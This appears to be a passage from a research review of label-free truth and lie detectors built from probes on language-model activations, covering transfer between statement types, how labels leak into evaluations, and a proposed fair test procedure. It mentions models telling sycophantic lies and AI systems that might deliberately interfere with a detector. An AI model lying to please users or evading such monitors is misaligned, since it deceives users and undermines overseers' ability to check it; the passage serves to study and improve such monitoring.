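Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the result less surprising, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe will also do well.

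Ying and colleagues also provide the best evidence for a shared direction. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A single probe trained on all the study's datasets, including several kinds of lie, did about as well on each dataset as a probe trained specifically for it. The researchers conclude that models have both general and specialized truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement may find a mixture of them.

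That conclusion is convincing, but it doesn't cover people who have a hard task and labels only from other, easier tasks. The probe that worked everywhere had labels from every kind of data it was tested on. More relevant tests leave the target task out of training entirely. Azizian and colleagues ran such tests and got poor results.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had more success with a much wider range of labelled data. When they trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, it was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% accurate on eight others, hardly better than guessing. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task the probe had not seen. About ten examples from each dataset were enough for good results, so variety mattered more than quantity. This suggests that the easy task Canavan and colleagues relied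 on may have been too narrow, although adding a few more datasets of simple statements made little difference in their early tests.

Whether transfer succeeds may also depend on how difficult the new task is. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", and also worked on question answering. Poulis and colleagues' probes, trained on single facts, transferred to negations and to statements joined by "and", but did much worse on counting. Even a probe trained on claims about lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The information was there, but training on labels from the easier task wasn't enough to find it. This is a problem for easy-to-hard generalization, because the tasks that people can't check are likely to involve many steps.

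Probes also transferred poorly to lies that please the user. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model answered a science question and then switched to the answer that a self-described expert preferred. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of statement had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these cases. The problem was smaller in base models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 in the base version but 0.62 in the chat version. Adding labelled examples of such lies to the training data largely solved the problem, but someone must first identify those lies.

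## How can a detector be tested when its real use has no labels?

Someone without labelled lies or labels from the task itself can't use remedies that require them. They can't measure a detector's accuracy either, so researchers test detectors on questions with known answers and hope that the results carry over. Fry and colleagues point out that researchers train CCS without labels but evaluate it with them. This is a fair test if they use the labels only to grade the detector. Often the labels also improve the detector's results, in ways that a user without labels couldn't copy.

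### Picking the better orientation

Burns et al. and Canavan et al. both used labels to decide which direction of their label-free probes meant "true", choosing whichever scored better. A detector that is right 30% of the time therefore counts as 70% accurate, because the rule reverses its answers.

Even a coin flip benefits. On 100 statements it gets 50 right on average, but a run that gets 46 right now counts as 54. For an even number of statements n, the average reported accuracy of a coin flip is

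½ + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the statements. This gives 59% for 20 statements, 54% for 100 and 52% for 400, the size of most of the test sets that Burns and colleagues used.

Orientation can add much more than two points to the average accuracy of probes with random weights. Similar statements have similar activations, so a random probe tends to put whole clusters of them on the same side, and its accuracy varies much more than that of coin flips. If that accuracy were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the average would be 50% before orientation and 75% after it. Roger's random probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* did average 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied that this was a little more evidence that accurate directions can be salient. That is compatible with orientation raising the average,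 because accuracies spread out this widely only if something related to truth accounts for much of the variation in the activations.

Orienting a probe separately on each dataset can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on five datasets and 10% of the time on five others. Choosing the better orientation for each dataset gives an average accuracy of 90%, but a user who had to choose one orientation for all ten would get 50%.

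A few labelled statements would be enough to decide which of a detector's two outputs means "true". If the detector is 70% accurate, choosing the orientation that matches most of 15 labelled statements gives the right one 95% of the time. But those statements must resemble the ones in real use. Jayabahu's probe for a secret value would have passed such a check on answers to allies, yet it was almost perfectly reversed on answers to rivals.

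### Orienting a probe with "and"

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how to work out, without labels, which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. The user picks two statements that the probe puts in different groups, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain". If the probe separates true statements from false ones, exactly one of these is true, and whichever one it is, "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false. The user then runs the probe on this combined sentence, and the group it lands in is the false one.

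Burns and colleagues said this was possible in principle but did not use it for their results. Bashkansky and colleagues later used the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised.

Random errors matter little if the user tries enough pairs. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, and that the probe sorts 80% of simple statements and 70% of "and" sentences correctly, with independent errors. When two statements land in different groups, the "and" sentence is in fact false 84% of the time. The probe therefore puts it in the false group

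(0.84 × 0.7) + (0.16 × 0.3) = 64%

of the time, and a majority vote over 101 separate pairs would almost always give the right orientation. If the probe sorted only 40% of "and" sentences correctly, the figure would be 43%, and adding more pairs would only make the wrong orientation more certain.

So the method depends on whether a probe for simple statements also works on compound ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. The probes that Bao and colleagues trained with labels on simple statements also worked on compound ones, though for three subjects they did noticeably better with "and" than with "or". *CCS on compound sentences* is closer to the intended use because it tests CCS itself, in about 500 evaluations. With Llama 2 70B, probes trained on either simple or compound sentences were unlikely to work on the other kind. Llama 3 70B showed some transfer, so the method may suit newer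 models better.

The "and" sentences in this procedure are nearly all false. If the user treats them as a new dataset and subtracts their average activations, as Burns and colleagues did for each of their datasets, the subtraction removes the difference that the user wants to measure. Adding an equal number of "or" sentences, nearly all true, would restore the balance, although the probe could then separate the sentences by the words "and" and "or" instead of by truth. The "or" sentences would also expose a probe that reacts only to length, since it would put both kinds in the same group.

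### Layers, pairs and stopping points

Researchers may also use labels to choose which layer to probe. Canavan and colleagues chose theirs using labelled mathematics problems, which is less of a problem than choosing it on the test set, where the best layer's score is partly luck. Suppose that probes on all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tests each on 100 statements and reports the highest score. If the layers' errors were independent, that score would be about 70%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

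Accuracy often differs between layers, as it did for HaloScope, so a user without labels can lose accuracy by choosing badly. Roger found that CCS on the last layer of GPT-J depended heavily on the final tokens of the prompt, and that it was much less affected by a distracting ending on earlier layers. A user could take a middle layer by default, or choose a layer using a measure that needs no labels. Burns and colleagues used such a measure, the CCS loss, to choose between a model's encoder and decoder, although a low loss is weak evidence of truth.

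*How well do truth probes generalise*, which compares eight ways of fitting probes on 18 datasets, notes in a footnote that its unsupervised methods used labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true" and to cut some questions down to one true and one false answer. Cutting the answers down balances the data, which a user couldn't do without labels. It also makes the task easier if the detector only has to rank the two answers correctly. Suppose true answers score 1 on average and false ones 0, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The detector is right 69% of the time when it judges answers one at a time with the best possible cut-off, and 76% of the time when it compares a true answer with a false one. The study scored most datasets by comparison, and where it couldn't, it used the cut-off that worked best according to the labels.

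A search or training run can also reach a good result and then get worse, as ICM did when Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce it. They considered it unfair to report only the peak result.

### Three wordings of one task

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* shows how much can depend on a user's innocent choice of prompt. The study gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, each with a true or false answer picked at random, and asked whether the answer was true. The default prompt contained nothing else. A "literal" version began with instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless completely certain. A "professor" version attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

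The label-free detectors were less accurate with the default wording than with either of the other two, and the difference was largest for the top principal component and k-means. True and false answers didn't form visible groups in plots of the activations with the default wording, but they grouped somewhat more clearly with the other two. The literal wording helped without mentioning a professor, so the improvement can't depend on having a character to imitate. Differences were less systematic in the two T5 models, and the original T5 mostly performed at chance with every wording.

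A warning about myths is relevant to questions about myths, so the study overstates its case when it calls the added instructions irrelevant and argues that a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on them. The warning may lead the model to process an answer as something a careful source would check rather than something people often repeat. But that doesn't help a user decide which wording to trust. Lin and colleagues had already found that the professor's text improved models' answers on TruthfulQA, so anyone who borrows it for those questions benefits from their labels, which wouldn't exist for a new subject.

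Burns and colleagues mostly avoided choosing a single wording by averaging over about nine per dataset. The exception was an experiment on how little data CCS needs, in which they trained only on the wording that gave ordinary prompting its highest accuracy, and finding that wording also requires labels.

### How a consistency rule can leak the answers

In mathematics, a user can apply ICM's consistency rule by comparing final answers. For TruthfulQA, which lists several answers to each question, writing the rule requires the answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that two answers to the same question must receive the same label if their ground-truth labels match, and different labels if they don't.

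Their example is a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, for which a group of contradictory answers all share one ground-truth label. Suppose there are five such answers, all false. There are 32 ways to label five answers, but the shared-label rule leaves only two, all true or all false. A model that is certain that one of them is false, perhaps because it represents London as a capital, then gets the other four right too. The rule also helps when the model isn't certain about any of the answers. If it is right about each answer 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over the five is right 84% of the time.

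The leak can also favour the correct option directly. When five contradictory answers are all marked "True", the model may find those labels harder to predict from one another, and ICM would then prefer "False". Shrivastava and colleagues say this might account for some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA, but they don't estimate how much. A fairer rule would allow at most one of several incompatible answers to be true, and a user could apply that rule from the text alone.

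### A test procedure

In a fair test, researchers fix the layer, the wording, the cut-off, the stopping point and the method of orientation before they see the test labels. They then compare the detector with a probe that has random weights, which, as Roger argued, is a better baseline than 50% accuracy because it goes through the same preparation and orientation. If random probes average 75% and CCS reaches 80%, its search has added 5 points, not the 30 that a comparison with 50% would suggest.

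Another baseline is to ask the model directly, which shows whether reading its activations improves on its own answers. In *How well do truth probes generalise*, 95% of the probes that transferred well captured something more than how likely a statement was, yet many did worse than a prompt that asked the model to be well calibrated. Bashkansky and colleagues added an "early exit" baseline, which turns an intermediate layer's activations into an answer as if the model ended there. When early exit works as well as CCS on the same layer, the accuracy comes from the layer's activations rather than from CCS itself. A detector that beats all these baselines may still be tracking something that only correlates with truth in the test data.

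A probe of the same form trained on labels gives a ceiling for the detector's accuracy. If that ceiling is low, the label-free method may not be the cause of a poor score. But dividing the detector's accuracy by the ceiling can make a weak detector look good. *How well do truth probes generalise* highlights probes that recover more than 80% of the best accuracy available on other datasets, but where that best accuracy is 60%, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, recovers 83% of it. The ceiling also depends on the quality of the labels, and some labels are debatable. One reader of the study pointed out that TruthfulQA has an official correct answer to "Are you conscious?".

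To test for distraction, the researcher adds a feature unrelated to truth, such as a character's opinion, and scores the detector's answers against both the truth and that feature. These four invented detectors show why both scores matter.

| What the detector does | Agreement with truth | Agreement with the added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows truth | 90% | 50% |
| Mostly follows the feature | 50% | 95% |
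| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Is right when truth and the feature agree, guesses when they conflict | 75% | 75% |

The truth scores alone wouldn't distinguish a detector that follows the feature from one that detects nothing. They would also make the last detector look mediocre but sound, even though it is useless wherever the feature indicates the wrong answer. Passing the test shows only that this feature, in this wording, doesn't mislead the detector on this model.

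A detector might also respond to a feature that ordinary text already has, such as how likely a sentence is, instead of whether it is true. In the discussion of the same study, a researcher who had built some of its datasets recommended testing with negated statements, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China". For Llama 2 70B, the truth of these statements correlated negatively with their probability (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish translations), so a detector of likely text would tend to label the true ones false and the false ones true. Truth probes often still worked on them. The participants agreed that this test separates truth from likelihood but not from what people believe.

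Researchers need to vary the class balance in training, as Canavan and colleagues did, while keeping the test set the same. This shows whether the method still finds the right direction when one class is rare in the training data, but not how useful the detector would be in practice, which depends on how rare that class is in real use. If a detector catches 90% of malicious command sequences and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and one sequence in 1,000 is malicious, then fewer than 1% of the sequences it flags will be malicious. Neither the AUROC nor the accuracy on balanced data would show this.

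Items without an answer show whether a detector expresses doubt where it should, provided that they cover the same subjects as the answerable ones.

Errors that the model repeats should be scored separately, as in the tests by Tan and colleagues. How many errors count as repeated depends on how many times the researcher asks. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, it has a 46% chance of giving that answer in all of 15 further attempts, but only an 8% chance in all of 50. Scores from studies that drew different numbers of answers are therefore hard to compare. The test also requires someone to know which repeated answers are wrong, so it can't be run in real use, where there are no labels.

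A user can mix easy items with known answers into the real data and check the detector's verdicts on them. This would catch a reversed orientation or a complete collapse. If the detector gets all 60 of 60 such items right, its error rate on items of that kind is probably below 5%. The result is weak evidence about harder items, because a detector that simulates human opinion would also pass. The easy items must also look like the rest of the data, or a method that fits itself to the mixture may just separate easy items from hard ones.

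### Failures that nobody notices

All but the last of these tests take place before the detector is used on its real task. Canavan and colleagues argue that this leaves a danger specific to label-free methods, which are most useful where nobody can check their answers. Their example is a detector meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the detector doesn't work, it reports no violations, but a working detector would do the same if the systems were obeying the law, so the failure could go unnoticed until it became catastrophic.

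Their stress tests reduce this risk but, as they acknowledge, can't remove it, because a real task may pose a challenge that no benchmark includes. The tests also leave out AI systems that deliberately interfere with the detector. Stress tests also become less useful with repeated use. In the discussion of the work by Shrivastava and colleagues, one commenter worried that developers would apply the smallest fix that passes the latest benchmark. A reply proposed a stricter standard, under which a method should solve most of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and reality.

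A user can still check whether the detector's verdicts contradict each other. Suppose the detector gives different verdicts on 30% of yes-or-no questions when the prompt is worded in two ways. One of the two verdicts is wrong each time, so the two error rates add up to at least 30%, and at least one version is wrong on 15% or more of the questions. The same calculation works for comparing two layers, two random starts or two models. It gives only a minimum error rate, because two versions that agree may both be wrong.

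Another check uses logic instead of known facts. Schouten and colleagues measured how a probe's score for a statement responds to the statements before it, in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For instance, if the text says that every bird in a room is a parrot and that Rio is a bird in that room, the score for "Rio is a parrot" should rise. A user can run this check on any subject, because logic determines which way the score should move. The study also found that a statement's position along the probe's direction partly determines the positions of later statements, which is evidence that the model uses that direction in its inferences.

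If a probe's scores don't change in response to such premises, or change in the wrong direction, the probe probably isn't detecting the model's beliefs. However, a probe that detects some well-informed person's opinions could also pass this check.
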